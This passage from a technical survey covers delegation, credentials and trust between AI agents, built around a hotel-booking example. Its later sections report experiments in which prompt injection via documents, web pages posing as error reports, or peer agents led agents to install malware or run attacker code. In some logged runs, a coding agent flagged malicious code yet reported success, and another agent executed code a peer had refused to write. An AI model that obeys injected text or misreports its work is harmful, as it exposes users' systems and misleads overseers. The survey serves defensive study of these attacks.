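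The permission rule is safe but may be too strict. If T's card allows it to make payments and read calendars, and H's allows it to reserve rooms, the two cards share no permissions, so neither agent can do anything in the session. Broader permissions such as network access would overlap, but they would barely limit what the agents could do in a booking.

The InterSAGE paper describes itself as a positioning paper and leaves formal proofs, performance tests and trial attacks for later, although one passage says the authors "prove" the security properties. It compares InterSAGE with more than 50 related efforts and concludes that no other architecture covers all four of InterSAGE's layers, but this comparison of features doesn't show that they work. The paper also leaves out of scope any prompt injection that makes an agent misuse permissions it really has.

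### The privacy objection

InterSAGE shows H all the attributes on T's card. The part that identifies the operator comes from a login with a service such as Google or GitHub, so a traveller who runs a personal agent could end up showing the same identity to every hotel, pharmacy and job site the agent visits.

Flanagan worries mainly that identifiers like this will let services link a person's activities across different parts of their life. Web tracking already does this, but agents could reveal more. Visits to several airline sites reveal little about a person, but an agent's instructions might show that the traveller needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition and is going to a job interview their employer doesn't know about.

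The risk depends on who shares the identifier. If a booking company runs T for a million travellers and signs with a single company key, H learns only which company it is dealing with. If the traveller runs T from a personal domain, the identifier reveals almost as much as a name. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a role or a company instead of an individual, and say that agents that need to stay unidentified should not use their protocol. This advice protects customers of large platforms much better than people who run their own agents.

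Selective disclosure is one response. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), a proposal since replaced by a newer draft, applied it to A2A. The issuer combines each fact about T with a random value, computes a digest of each combination, and signs the list of digests. T then reveals only the facts H needs, with their random values, and H checks them against the signed list. The random values stop H from working out the other facts by trying every possible answer.

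Hiding facts doesn't prevent tracking, however. According to a version of the proposal on the IETF's site, identical presentations allow tracking across contexts. Two hotels that received the same signed list could match their copies even if T had revealed different facts to each. To avoid this, the issuer can give T a batch of credentials, each with new random values and a new key, for T to use once each.

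With pairwise identifiers, T uses a different name and key for each service. H recognises T when it returns, but two hotels can't match their records by T's identifier. This conflicts with reputation, because H can't look up what other hotels thought of T. The once-per-marketplace certificates that Friedman and Resnick proposed are a compromise, since T would build one record in each marketplace, unrelated to its records elsewhere. Once T gives hotels a passport number or an email address, they can use that to match their records instead. Pairwise identifiers are therefore most useful while T is comparing prices, since it can put off sharing those details until it books.

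T can sometimes prove its authority without giving any identity. Flanagan points out that a service can confirm that an agent is allowed to do something without learning who gave it permission. A bank could sign a statement that the holder of a one-time key may spend up to €300, and H would need to know only that the bank will pay. Zou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs for a similar purpose in future versions of InterSAGE, so that T could prove that its card includes a required permission without revealing the rest.

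Disputes are harder to settle without names, and Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. The bank could keep the traveller's name and disclose it only if something goes wrong. It could then link all the traveller's one-time keys, and if H had to contact the bank to check each one, the bank would also learn where the traveller was booking. Hotels could avoid these individual checks by all downloading the same published list of cancelled credentials.

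## How authority is passed along a chain of agents

T can book a room without naming the traveller if a bank promises to pay whoever holds a one-time key. T passes some of its authority to H, and H asks P to charge the traveller. P then has to work out how much of the traveller's authority has reached H.

### Borrowing a token or acting under one's own name

The easiest way for T to pass on authority is to send H its own access token, which H then presents to P as though it were T. This is impersonation. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard, contrast it with delegation, in which H acts under its own name. Suppose T may spend €400 and wants H to charge €180:

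| | H uses T's token | H acts as itself, for the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| What P sees | A request from T for the traveller | A request from H for the traveller, and perhaps T's name as an earlier link |
| What H could spend | €400 | €180 |
| How to stop H alone | Nobody can, because cancelling the token also stops T | Cancel H's credential |
| What an auditor finds after a false charge | T's name on every charge | H's name on the charges H made |

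Jones and colleagues allow an impersonation token to be limited in scope or time, or to work only once, so the bank could issue H a token for €180 that names only the traveller. P and the auditor still wouldn't have H's name. That may be acceptable for an older service that can handle only one name per request, but it makes disputes between strangers much harder to settle.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) advises against forwarding tokens. Each service that receives a forwarded token is another place where someone can steal it, for example from a log file. If T's token requires proof of possession, H can't use a copy unless T signs H's requests.

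### One chain, step by step

Suppose the traveller lets T spend €400 by Friday. T finds a room and lets H charge €180 for that one booking, and on Tuesday H asks P to take the money. Each party signs a credential or request with its own key:

| | Traveller to T | T to H | H's request to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed with | The traveller's key | T's key | H's key |
| Who may use it | The holder of T's key | The holder of H's key | |
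| What it allows | Travel costs, €400 in total | One charge of up to €180, for booking 7302 | Charge €180 for booking 7302 |
| Expires | Friday, 23:59 | Wednesday, 18:00 | After one minute |
| Where it works | Any payment agent the bank accepts | P | P |
| Further handovers allowed | 1 | 0 | |
| Also contains | | A digest of the traveller's credential | A digest of T's credential, and a random number from P |

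H sends P the request, both credentials and the bank's certificate for the traveller's key. P then makes six checks:

1. Signatures. P uses the bank's key to check the traveller's certificate, the traveller's key to check T's credential, and so on down the chain. If H changes €180 to €380, T's signature no longer matches.
2. Narrowing. Each step must allow no more than the one before it. T could sign a credential letting H charge €500, and the signature would be valid, but P would refuse it because T had only €400 to give.
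3. Expiry. Both credentials and the request must still be valid, and T's credential to H can't outlast Friday.
4. Depth. The traveller allowed one further handover, and T used it. If H passes its authority to a debt collector's agent, P refuses the collector.
5. Intended recipient. The credential from T names P. If P sends a copy to another payment agent, that agent should refuse it.
6. Proof of possession. H has signed P's random number, so a thief who copies both credentials still can't use them without H's secret key.

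This is the "speaks for" proof with limits attached to each step. P also needs to know whether H has already charged for booking 7302 and how much of the €400 is left. The credentials can't supply either fact, though P can find the first in its own records. T could give three hotels a credential for €180 each, and each would pass the narrowing check, although together they come to €540. If the hotels use three different payment agents, only the bank can see the total. Comparing each credential with its parent therefore limits each branch of the chain, but limiting the sum of the branches requires someone to keep a running total.

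### Token exchange

Most existing services don't check chains like this one. They use OAuth, the standard that lets a person connect an app to a calendar without giving the app their password. An authorization server, run in this example by the traveller's bank, asks the traveller for approval and then issues an access token. OAuth is nearly two decades old, and its working group spent September discussing whether its long-standing assumptions still hold, partly because of agents (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*).

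The standard by Jones and colleagues adds a way to trade one token for another:

1. T calls H and sends a token that H's service accepts.
2. H sends this token to the bank's server, proves its own identity and says that it wants to use the new token at P.
3. The server checks the token and decides whether H may act for the traveller. The token may contain a "may_act" field that names H as an eligible actor, but the field is optional.
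4. The server issues H a new token for P. The one in the standard's own example lasts 60 seconds.

For the €180 charge, the contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://bank.example",
  "aud": "https://p.example",
  "sub": "traveller",
  "scope": "charge:booking-7302:max-180",
  "exp": 1796724060,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://hotel.example/H",
    "act": { "sub": "https://travelapp.example/T" }
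  }
}
```

The fields "iss", "aud" and "sub" name the issuer, the intended recipient and the person the token is about, and "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The "act" field names the current actor, H, and contains another "act" field for the previous actor, T. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor in the innermost one.

Under the rule set by Jones and colleagues, P may base its access decision only on the outer fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are just informational. So even if P has heard that someone has taken over T, it cannot refuse H's charge on that ground. It would have to rely on the bank's server to stop issuing tokens.

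The rule makes more sense given that the bank's server writes the history and signs the whole token, and the standard doesn't require T or H to sign its own step. Suppose the server accepts any valid token for the traveller from any agent that can prove its identity. A dishonest agent, X, that obtained T's token could exchange it for a new one under its own name. The server would then sign a token recording that T had delegated to X, although T had never dealt with X. A "may_act" field naming H would prevent this if the server checks it.

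Token exchange doesn't guarantee a narrower token either. Jones and colleagues mention narrower tokens as one possible result and suggest limiting scope to reduce abuse, but they leave the decision to each server's policy. A requester can also ask for more than it realises, because every permission requested applies at every service named. If H asks to charge and refund at both P and a loyalty scheme, it is requesting four rights when it may need only one.

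Several drafts try to fill these gaps. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check the path across successive exchanges. They differ in how much of the path they disclose, since H may not want P to know which travel apps it works with. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) deals with the more basic problem that OAuth's token formats have no consistent way to represent a delegated actor.

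The example so far has had one authorization server. If P accepts tokens only from a different one, Kasselman and colleagues recommend an extra step. H exchanges its token at the bank's server for a signed grant, then takes the grant to P's server, which issues a new token. P's server must already trust the bank's, so the problem of trusting strangers moves from the agents to the servers. It may be easier to solve there, because there are far fewer banks than agents. But Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing mechanisms assume one trust domain and few handovers, and can't adequately constrain or verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly between companies.

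### Macaroons

With token exchange, H needs the server's help to get a narrower token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a credential that any holder can narrow offline. It uses a keyed hash, HMAC, which turns a key and a text into a short value. Nobody can feasibly compute the value for a given text without the key, or recover the key from the value.

Suppose the bank keeps a secret key K and issues a macaroon with the identifier "id". The signature changes each time someone adds a restriction:

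- s₀ = HMAC(K, id)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most €400 in total, by Friday")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "at most €180, booking 7302, by Wednesday")

The bank gives T the identifier, the first restriction and s₁. T adds the second restriction, computes s₂ using s₁ as the key, and sends H the identifier, both restrictions and s₂. T keeps s₁ to itself. To verify the macaroon, the bank repeats the calculation from K and checks that the result is s₂. It then checks that the charge meets every restriction.

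H can add further restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove T's without s₁, which it can't compute from s₂. Adding "at most €1,000" wouldn't help H either, because the bank requires all the limits to hold and the lowest is still €180. The arithmetic enforces this narrowing, so it doesn't depend on a server's policy.

The drawback for strangers is that checking a macaroon requires K, so P can't verify it alone and has to send it to the bank. Later designs such as Biscuit use public-key signatures instead, so anyone with the issuer's public key can check a token. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, which means anyone who copies it can use it. Before sending it, H should add conditions that it works only at P and pays only into the hotel's account, so that a thief would gain little.

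A macaroon can also require evidence from someone else. T could add a restriction that the charge needs a fresh confirmation from the travel app. H would then have to obtain that confirmation and present it with the macaroon. This lets the app ask the traveller for approval, or withhold its confirmation after a cancellation.

A macaroon enforces the €180 limit but doesn't show whether T, H or someone else added it. A nested "act" field gives an auditor the names but doesn't guarantee that the limits shrank along the way. A signed chain like the one in the table enforces the limits and shows the names, but P has to accept and process a new kind of credential.

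### The current proposals

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, using three tokens. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token links the two and sets out what the agent may do. The paper also proposes translating instructions in ordinary language into access rules that software can enforce and people can inspect. However, an agent translating an instruction such as "somewhere quiet near the conference" may misread it, and the resulting rules would then enforce the mistake.

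Kasselman and colleagues start with the software. They treat an agent as a workload like any other, and their draft combines existing standards to give it an identity, short-lived credentials and OAuth tokens. The WIMSE working group has adopted the text of Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a group draft known as AIMS, after the Agent Identity Management System it describes. In the July version:

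- The language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, so that injected text can't talk it into revealing them.
- A service that splits a request among several internal programs should trade the access token for a transaction token. This is tied to one transaction, so a program that leaks it can't cause a second charge or a larger one.
- If a user clicks "approve" inside the agent's own interface, that isn't enough by itself. The authorization server has to confirm the approval, for example by sending a message to the traveller's phone.

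The draft says that approvals in the middle of a task need more design work. It also doesn't cover how to turn a user's goal into a list of permissions, a problem South and colleagues try to address.

Two other proposals, developed independently, are both called AAuth (Flanagan, 2026, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*). Dick Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. In its early versions, every agent has its own signing key and signs each request, so it can approach a service where nobody has registered it, which suits T and H well. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's extends OAuth. Its 2025 versions are for people who reach an agent by telephone or text message and so can't approve a request on a web page. The agent collects identifying details in conversation and uses them to get a limited token. A central concern is that a model might invent details that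 match the wrong person.

A related draft, *Workload Authorization Grant* by Carleton, Steele and colleagues (2026), lets a service issue a token to an agent it has never seen if the service already trusts the platform that hosts the agent. The draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf, so H could use it to access P but not to spend the traveller's money.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, move enforcement into an operating system for agents. In this design, from the group behind InterSAGE, the kernel that holds an agent's secret key also controls its access to models, tools and memory. An agent that wants to create a sub-agent has to ask the kernel, which does four things:

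1. It checks that the sub-agent's permissions are a strict subset of the parent's.
2. It refuses if the chain would exceed a set depth.
3. It issues the sub-agent an identity card that expires no later than the parent's.
4. It cancels every card below the parent if someone revokes the parent's.

Permissions can also come from several places, and the kernel allows only what all of them permit:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

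Here S_dev is what the developer declared, S_ops is what the operator granted, and S_ctx is what the kernel classifies as suitable in the current context. If the developer allows payments, calendar access and email, the operator allows payments and email, and the context rules out email, the agent can only make payments.

The kernel makes narrowing hard to skip, because even an agent whose model has been fooled can't create a sub-agent more powerful than itself. But the strict-subset rule may go too far, because taken literally it would stop an agent whose only permission is "charge" from passing that permission on. The sub-agent would have the same permissions as its parent. The rule could work for the €180 charge only if permissions were more fine-grained, for example if they specified amounts. The guarantee also holds only where the kernel is installed. T's operator can install it on its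 own machines, but T would need attestation or some other evidence that a hotel it has never dealt with has installed it too.

### What the November meetings left open

At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, a session called AUDIT dealt with tracing delegation. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, had requested a session in May, citing agents that act for users across many services and organisations, but the IETF declined that request on 6 July. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from the same effort, is meant to let an auditor rebuild the whole path from what the user wanted to what the agents did, including each handover and each decision to allow access.

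The November session couldn't settle the format of an audit trail because it was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which explores whether there is enough interest and agreement to start a working group. The IETF's agenda ruled out presentations of proposed solutions and set aside 30 minutes for open discussion of the scope and charter. It also listed privacy and the difference between logging and auditing as discussion topics. Kühlewind and a co-organiser had told the OAuth group in May that auditing would probably depend on its work on authorization and delegation, so even a working group would probably have to wait for that work.

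The meeting also left unanswered how much a service should learn about the chain behind a request. Flanagan, who followed the sessions, thinks it may be as hard to decide when to use the available mechanisms, and what information to send through them, as it was to invent them. A full record of the chain would help the traveller recover €180 from a dishonest hotel, but it would also show P which travel app the traveller uses and perhaps what the traveller asked it to do.

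### Cancelling authority

Suppose an attacker gets H's secret key on Tuesday at 10:00. H's credential is valid until Wednesday at 18:00, so the attacker has up to 32 hours to use it. With a five-minute credential, the attacker would have at most five minutes. Kasselman and colleagues prefer short lifetimes for this reason, and because short lifetimes reduce the need for a separate way to cancel credentials.

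Short lifetimes put more load on the issuer, though. An agent that renews every five minutes does so 288 times a day, and a million such agents would send the issuer about 3,300 requests a second. If the issuer is down for more than five minutes, all the agents stop. Short lifetimes also do little against an attacker who controls H's machine, because H will keep renewing its credential until the issuer learns of the attack and refuses.

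Alternatively, P can ask the bank at each charge whether the credentials are still valid. Cancellation then takes effect immediately, but P needs a rule for when the bank doesn't answer. If P refuses the charge, an attacker can stop payments by knocking out the bank's server, and if P accepts it, an attacker can knock out the server to avoid the check. P could reasonably accept a €10 charge without an answer and refuse one for €180.

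Kasselman and colleagues also describe notices that an issuer sends to subscribers when it cancels access or suspects a stolen token. Recipients must then stop relying on stored tokens and decisions. This is faster than waiting for tokens to expire and uses fewer resources than constant checks, but P has to subscribe first, and it may not have done so for a bank whose customers it has never served.

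If the traveller cancels T's credential, the effect on H depends on the design:

- In the signed chain, H's credential depends on T's, so P should refuse both. This works only if P checks the status of every credential in the chain and not just the last one.
- With token exchange, H's token can survive. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a single event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. A 60-second token would soon expire, but the server may also have given H a refresh token, which H can use to get new ones. Passing on the cancellation is up to each implementation.
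- With macaroons, the bank can reject the identifier, which disables every copy derived from it. It can't cancel H's copy alone unless T added a restriction that sets it apart.
- AgentKernel cancels the whole subtree at once. Within one kernel that is plausible, but a service run by another company will know about it only when it next consults the registry.

Cancelling everything below a parent is the safe choice after a theft, but it also stops legitimate work. If the traveller loses a phone and cancels T's credential, H may lose its authority before it has charged for the room, and the hotel may give the room to someone else. The damage is greater when many agents share a parent. Anyone who can trick an issuer into revoking a large travel company's credential can stop all of that company's bookings without stealing anything. Cancellation doesn't reverse past actions, so the traveller needs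 a refund to recover money that P has already taken.

### What narrowing can and can't prevent

Narrowing authority at every step limits how much an attacker can spend, but it does not by itself make a chain safe. If P checks the narrowing and the bank keeps a running total, an attacker who takes over H can charge at most €180, and one who takes over T can spend at most €400. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so they hold even if injected text has completely fooled the model.

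But the limits may allow an agent to do more than the traveller intends. Suppose the room costs €150 and T authorises up to €180 to allow for tourist tax. The tax is only €8, but H charges €180. All of P's checks pass, and the traveller overpays by €22.

Flanagan raises two cases that show what a credential can and can't prevent. In one, an agent exceeds the budget for a trip, which a spending limit would prevent. In the other, the agent buys something its user specifically told it not to buy. A credential prevents that only if someone turned the instruction into a limit that P can check. "No hotels on a main road" would be hard to write as such a limit, and P couldn't check it.

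Limits on money work better than limits on information. If an attacker spends €180, the traveller still has €220 left. But if H needs the traveller's passport number, letting H read it even once is enough for it to leak. Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. If T may read the traveller's calendar and send messages to hotels, injected text could lead it to send the calendar to a hotel. Neither permission is broader than the one it was derived from, and T would have used both as its credential allows.

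Zou and colleagues' motivating example has the same structure. One agent reviews changes to a program and another releases the approved ones. An attacker hides instructions in a comment, the reviewing agent repeats them in its summary, and the releasing agent puts malicious code into use. Releasing code is that agent's job, so narrowing its authority wouldn't have helped much. AgentKernel also filters incoming text and labels each stored item with its source. These defences have to recognise or contain malicious text, which is harder than comparing €180 with €400.

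Designers can reduce the gap by making credentials more specific. If T's credential to H names the hotel, the dates and the exact price of €158, H has almost no room to misuse it. But someone must settle those details first. If T's model chooses them, an attacker can target T instead. If the traveller approves them, the traveller does part of the work T was supposed to take over. Checking one charge takes a few seconds, but a company whose agents make 500 purchases a day would need staff to check 500 requests, and the staff would probably start approving them without reading them.

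## Experiments on whether language-model agents believe other agents

T's language model still has to decide what to do with H's messages, however narrow T's credential is. H might say that the room is no longer available and suggest another, or ask T to run a small program to confirm the booking. Researchers study such decisions by sending models the same request from different sources and counting how often the models comply.

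### One command from three sources

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make agents install malware that would give an attacker control of the agent's computer. They built the agents with LangChain and LangGraph, two common toolkits, and gave them a tool for running commands. The malicious command reached the model in one of three ways:

- **From a user.** The command was in the message the user typed.
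- **From a document.** The user asked an innocent question, and the agent retrieved a document with the command hidden in it.
- **From another agent.** One agent retrieved such a document, then asked a second agent to run the command.

The July 2025 version of the paper tested 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fourteen of them (82.4%) installed the malware when another agent asked them to. A revised version tested 18 models and reports a rate of 100%, but secondary sources still cite the earlier figure.

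Most of the difference comes from how the two versions count vulnerable models. Each model faced one prompt in the first version and six in the revision, which combined two wordings with three forms of the command and allowed up to three runs of each prompt. A model counted as vulnerable after a single success. One of the six prompts appears to be the original, and on that prompt 15 of the 18 models (83%) ran the command for another agent, almost the same share as in the first version.

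| Share that ran the malware | User | Document | Another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version: 17 models, one prompt | 41% | 53% | 82% |
| Revision: 18 models, at least one of six prompts | 94% | 83% | 100% |
| Revision: average over all six prompts | 74% | 58% | 81% |
| Revision: first wording only | 61% | 50% | 91% |
| Revision: second wording only | 87% | 67% | 72% |

The last three rows come from adding up the revision's results for each model and prompt. On average, another agent was only slightly more persuasive than a user.

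### Looser rules for agents, or an assigned task?

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply looser security rules to other agents than to people, because safety training has concentrated on requests from people. Their best example is Llama 4, which refused all six prompts when they came from a user or a document, but ran four of the six for another agent. The bottom row of the table fits this explanation less well. With the second wording, which told the model to disregard what it knew, models obeyed a user more often than they obeyed another agent.

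The set-up also changed more than the source of the command. The receiving agent's standing instructions said that other agents would invoke it to complete specific operations, so a request from another agent looked like its assigned job. In the revision's example, the agent also received the command without the suspicious text that had surrounded it in the document. In the first version, the user test asked the model to judge whether the text was malicious before running anything, which probably made it more cautious.

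The tool's capabilities seem to have mattered at least as much as the source of the request. When Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the general command tool with one that only checked whether a machine was reachable, the attack still worked when it came from a user or a document. It failed in every case when it came from another agent, because the receiving agent picked out the machine's address and ignored the rest. With a file-search tool that could also run commands, the attack from another agent worked again on all three models tested.

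Other experiments support explanations that don't depend on the sender being an agent, such as how the request is framed. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026) tested agents on the same harmful requests framed in different ways. In its leading example, the agent refused in writing every time but still made unsafe tool calls when the requester invoked authority or offered to take responsibility, which a count of written refusals would have missed.

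Rank can also affect whether an agent complies with another agent's request. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had one agent ask another for unsafe content, and agents with lower status in the scenario complied more often. Some of the prompts were very mild, such as a request for a dirty joke, so the result may not carry over to malware. But an agent told in its instructions that other agents invoke it is plainly in a subordinate role.

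The models may also be too helpful to everyone. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers sent requests to live agents that belonged to someone else. The agents complied with most of the requests, in one case disclosing 124 email records, and refused only the overtly suspicious ones. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), agents acted on planted requests at similar rates whichever sender the request named. When it named a friend, the rate was 48% across 46 scenarios. This is evidence against the idea that models apply separate rules to each kind of sender. A better test of Lupinacci and colleagues' reading would keep the message and the standing instructions identical and change only whether a person or an agent sent the message.

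The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If models trusted agents in particular, T's developers could label H's messages as coming from a stranger. If models help anyone who asks, it would be better to restrict what T may do. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) favours restriction. Its agents shared a message channel, and some controlled resources that others wanted changed. When agents were told to send their requests only to an administrator, those controlling the resources still acted on requests they saw in the channel. Telling each agent to do only its own task worked better.

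### When a coordinator relays a stranger's instructions

T might be a team in which an orchestrator plans the work and assigns it to agents that browse the web, read files or run code. The orchestrator would then receive text from H's website as a report from T's own browsing agent.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked teams like this in three open-source frameworks, with agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. The user asked for something harmless, such as the contents of a web page. The page contained text written to look like an error report, which the browsing agent passed on. The orchestrator treated it as information about how to finish the job and had the attacker's program executed. For comparison, the researchers also tried older prompt injection texts and direct requests to run malicious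 code.

| Framework | How it chooses the next agent | Malicious web page | Older injection text | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | Orchestrator with a task ledger | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen | Orchestrator without a ledger | 64% | Not given | 1% |
| AutoGen | Fixed rotation | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | Default orchestrator | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | Data Interpreter | 45% | 0% | 50% |

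The three AutoGen averages in the web page column are probably too low. The paper's rates for individual models average 67%, 70% and 77%, which are the figures listed for an attack through a local file, so the two sets of averages seem to have been switched.

GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly, and refused outright 72% of the time. But in the web page attack, teams using GPT-4o ran the code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the framework.

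Some of the logs show how this happened. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the program. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some with a note not to execute it, and a third agent executed it. The framework did not require the other agents to stop when one refused.

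Triedman and colleagues describe the deceived agents as confused deputies, like Hardy's compiler. The orchestrator trusts its browsing agent to report honestly, and the browsing agent does report what it found, but the fact that a stranger wrote it gets lost. Ordinary code could label text from outside and stop it from triggering the code-running agent, but then the orchestrator could not respond to some genuine error messages.

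The frameworks in these tests ran close to their default settings, so the rates are what a developer got in early 2025 without adding defences. All the agents belonged to one user and worked as a single team, so the tests did not measure whether the text would spread to other companies' agents.

### Two providers, one tool name

An agent can also send a request to the wrong party without being persuaded to. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks of MCP, A2A and two less common protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Agora lets agents negotiate their own message formats, and ANP uses decentralised identifiers. Most of the comparison is expert judgement, but it includes one experiment, on MCP alone.

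They connected a client to two MCP servers, one genuine and one run by an attacker. Both offered a payment tool with the same name, and the client had to choose between them. MCP doesn't tie a tool's name cryptographically to its provider, so the client needs some other rule. The researchers tried several, with 100 trials for each condition:

- If the client took the first match, it chose the attacker every time the attacker came first in the list, and never when the genuine provider did.
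- If it picked the description that best fitted the task, it chose the attacker every time the attacker had added reassuring words to its description, and never when only the genuine provider had them.
- If the attacker copied the genuine description exactly and the client broke ties at random, it chose the attacker 52 times.

These results follow almost directly from the rules, and 52 out of 100 is about what a coin toss would give. The client made its choices with ordinary code, and the paper names no language model, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily a model is fooled. It does show that a client can follow MCP correctly and still send a payment request to the wrong company. Anbiaee and colleagues propose making the provider part of the tool's identity and verifying it with a signature. T could then accept only the payment tool from P's domain, if it already knew which domain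 was P's. Experiments with manipulated Agent Cards test a related weakness, in which a model does read the descriptions.

### When every agent leaves the checking to another

Agents can also rely on one another too much when nobody is attacking them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with cost. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible. A team had one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

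| Model | Team's safety score on the sepsis task, compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 5 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 point lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower |
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower |

The safety score is the percentage of sepsis cases that the program caught. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on this task. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, its gap was the smallest at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

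Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they found fewer dangerous errors, and they were less likely to fix those they found. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether agents in each run tested the program, found the errors and fixed them.

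This adjustment is statistical, so it can't prove that the missing checks caused the gap. The researchers also used a Claude model to label the behaviour. The model had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support each label with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Many obvious remedies didn't reliably help, including telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety and having coders review each other's work, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable change was to appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to edit anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the task. The written requirements seem to have made agents' individual decisions more cautious, but didn't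 make them test more.

In the booking, T could skip a check on the final price because it assumes P will do it, while P assumes T already has. The experiment involved cooperative agents under one manager, so it doesn't show how often strangers would do this. The remedy is also harder to apply here because no agent in the booking has authority over the other two. The traveller's bank or the marketplace would have to assign the check to one of them.

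### Choosing partners from past dealings

Checking everything has a downside too, and a sensible agent should check a reliable partner less. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested this with a game in which four agents try to escape from a room. Each knows the answer to one of four puzzles, and the team escapes only if someone submits all four answers correctly. An agent can pay a coin to check another's puzzle. An agent that submits a wrong answer dies, but if nobody submits anything, the game kills one agent at random. Three of the agents ran the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that made it reliable or unreliable.

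Chen measured trust by how much less a model checked than it did with no memory of earlier games. With a partner that was always right, four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 6.2 to 5.7.

After an agent made a mistake, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed their extra checks at that agent, whereas the two Claude models rechecked the whole team. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit after two failures in a row, but only 24% when the two failures were far apart. An agent that cheats occasionally might therefore attract less suspicion than one that cheats the same number of times in quick succession.

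In another condition, the partner was reliable for three games and then failed twice. Opus raised its checks from 1.3 to 2.5 a game, still only about half as many as when it had no history. Kamvar and colleagues' reputation system was similarly lenient towards cheats with a good record. Low trust did worse in Chen's game, because the model that never learned to trust usually died from indecision. But Chen set the penalties, and a booking agent that fails to decide would lose only a room.

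T can judge a stranger such as H only by reputation. *CoopEval* (2026) tested several ways of sustaining cooperation between models in games where each player gains by cheating. Information about a player's reputation sustained cooperation significantly less well than repeated games with the same partner. The models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. More detailed information about a player's past slightly reduced cooperation.

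This is a serious problem for the reputation systems described earlier, all of which assume that a good record makes others more willing to deal with an agent. T's developers could avoid it by having ordinary code apply the threshold instead of showing the score to the model. For example, the code could refuse to pay a deposit above €100 to any hotel below a certain score.

Agents also choose badly from long lists. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The better models came close to the best possible result when given the three best matches, but with ordinary keyword search they did worse as the list grew. Increasing the results from 3 to 100 lowered the benefit to customers by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for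 Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw, and agents tended to accept early offers. A hotel could therefore gain more from ranking high in a registry, or from replying quickly, than from offering a better room.

Even irrelevant descriptions can affect which partner an agent chooses. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), agents chose among partners of equal ability but different described personalities. Conscientious agents mostly chose "vigilant" or "open" partners over other conscientious ones. A seller could therefore describe its agent as having whichever personality attracts the most customers.

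### Do newer models resist better?

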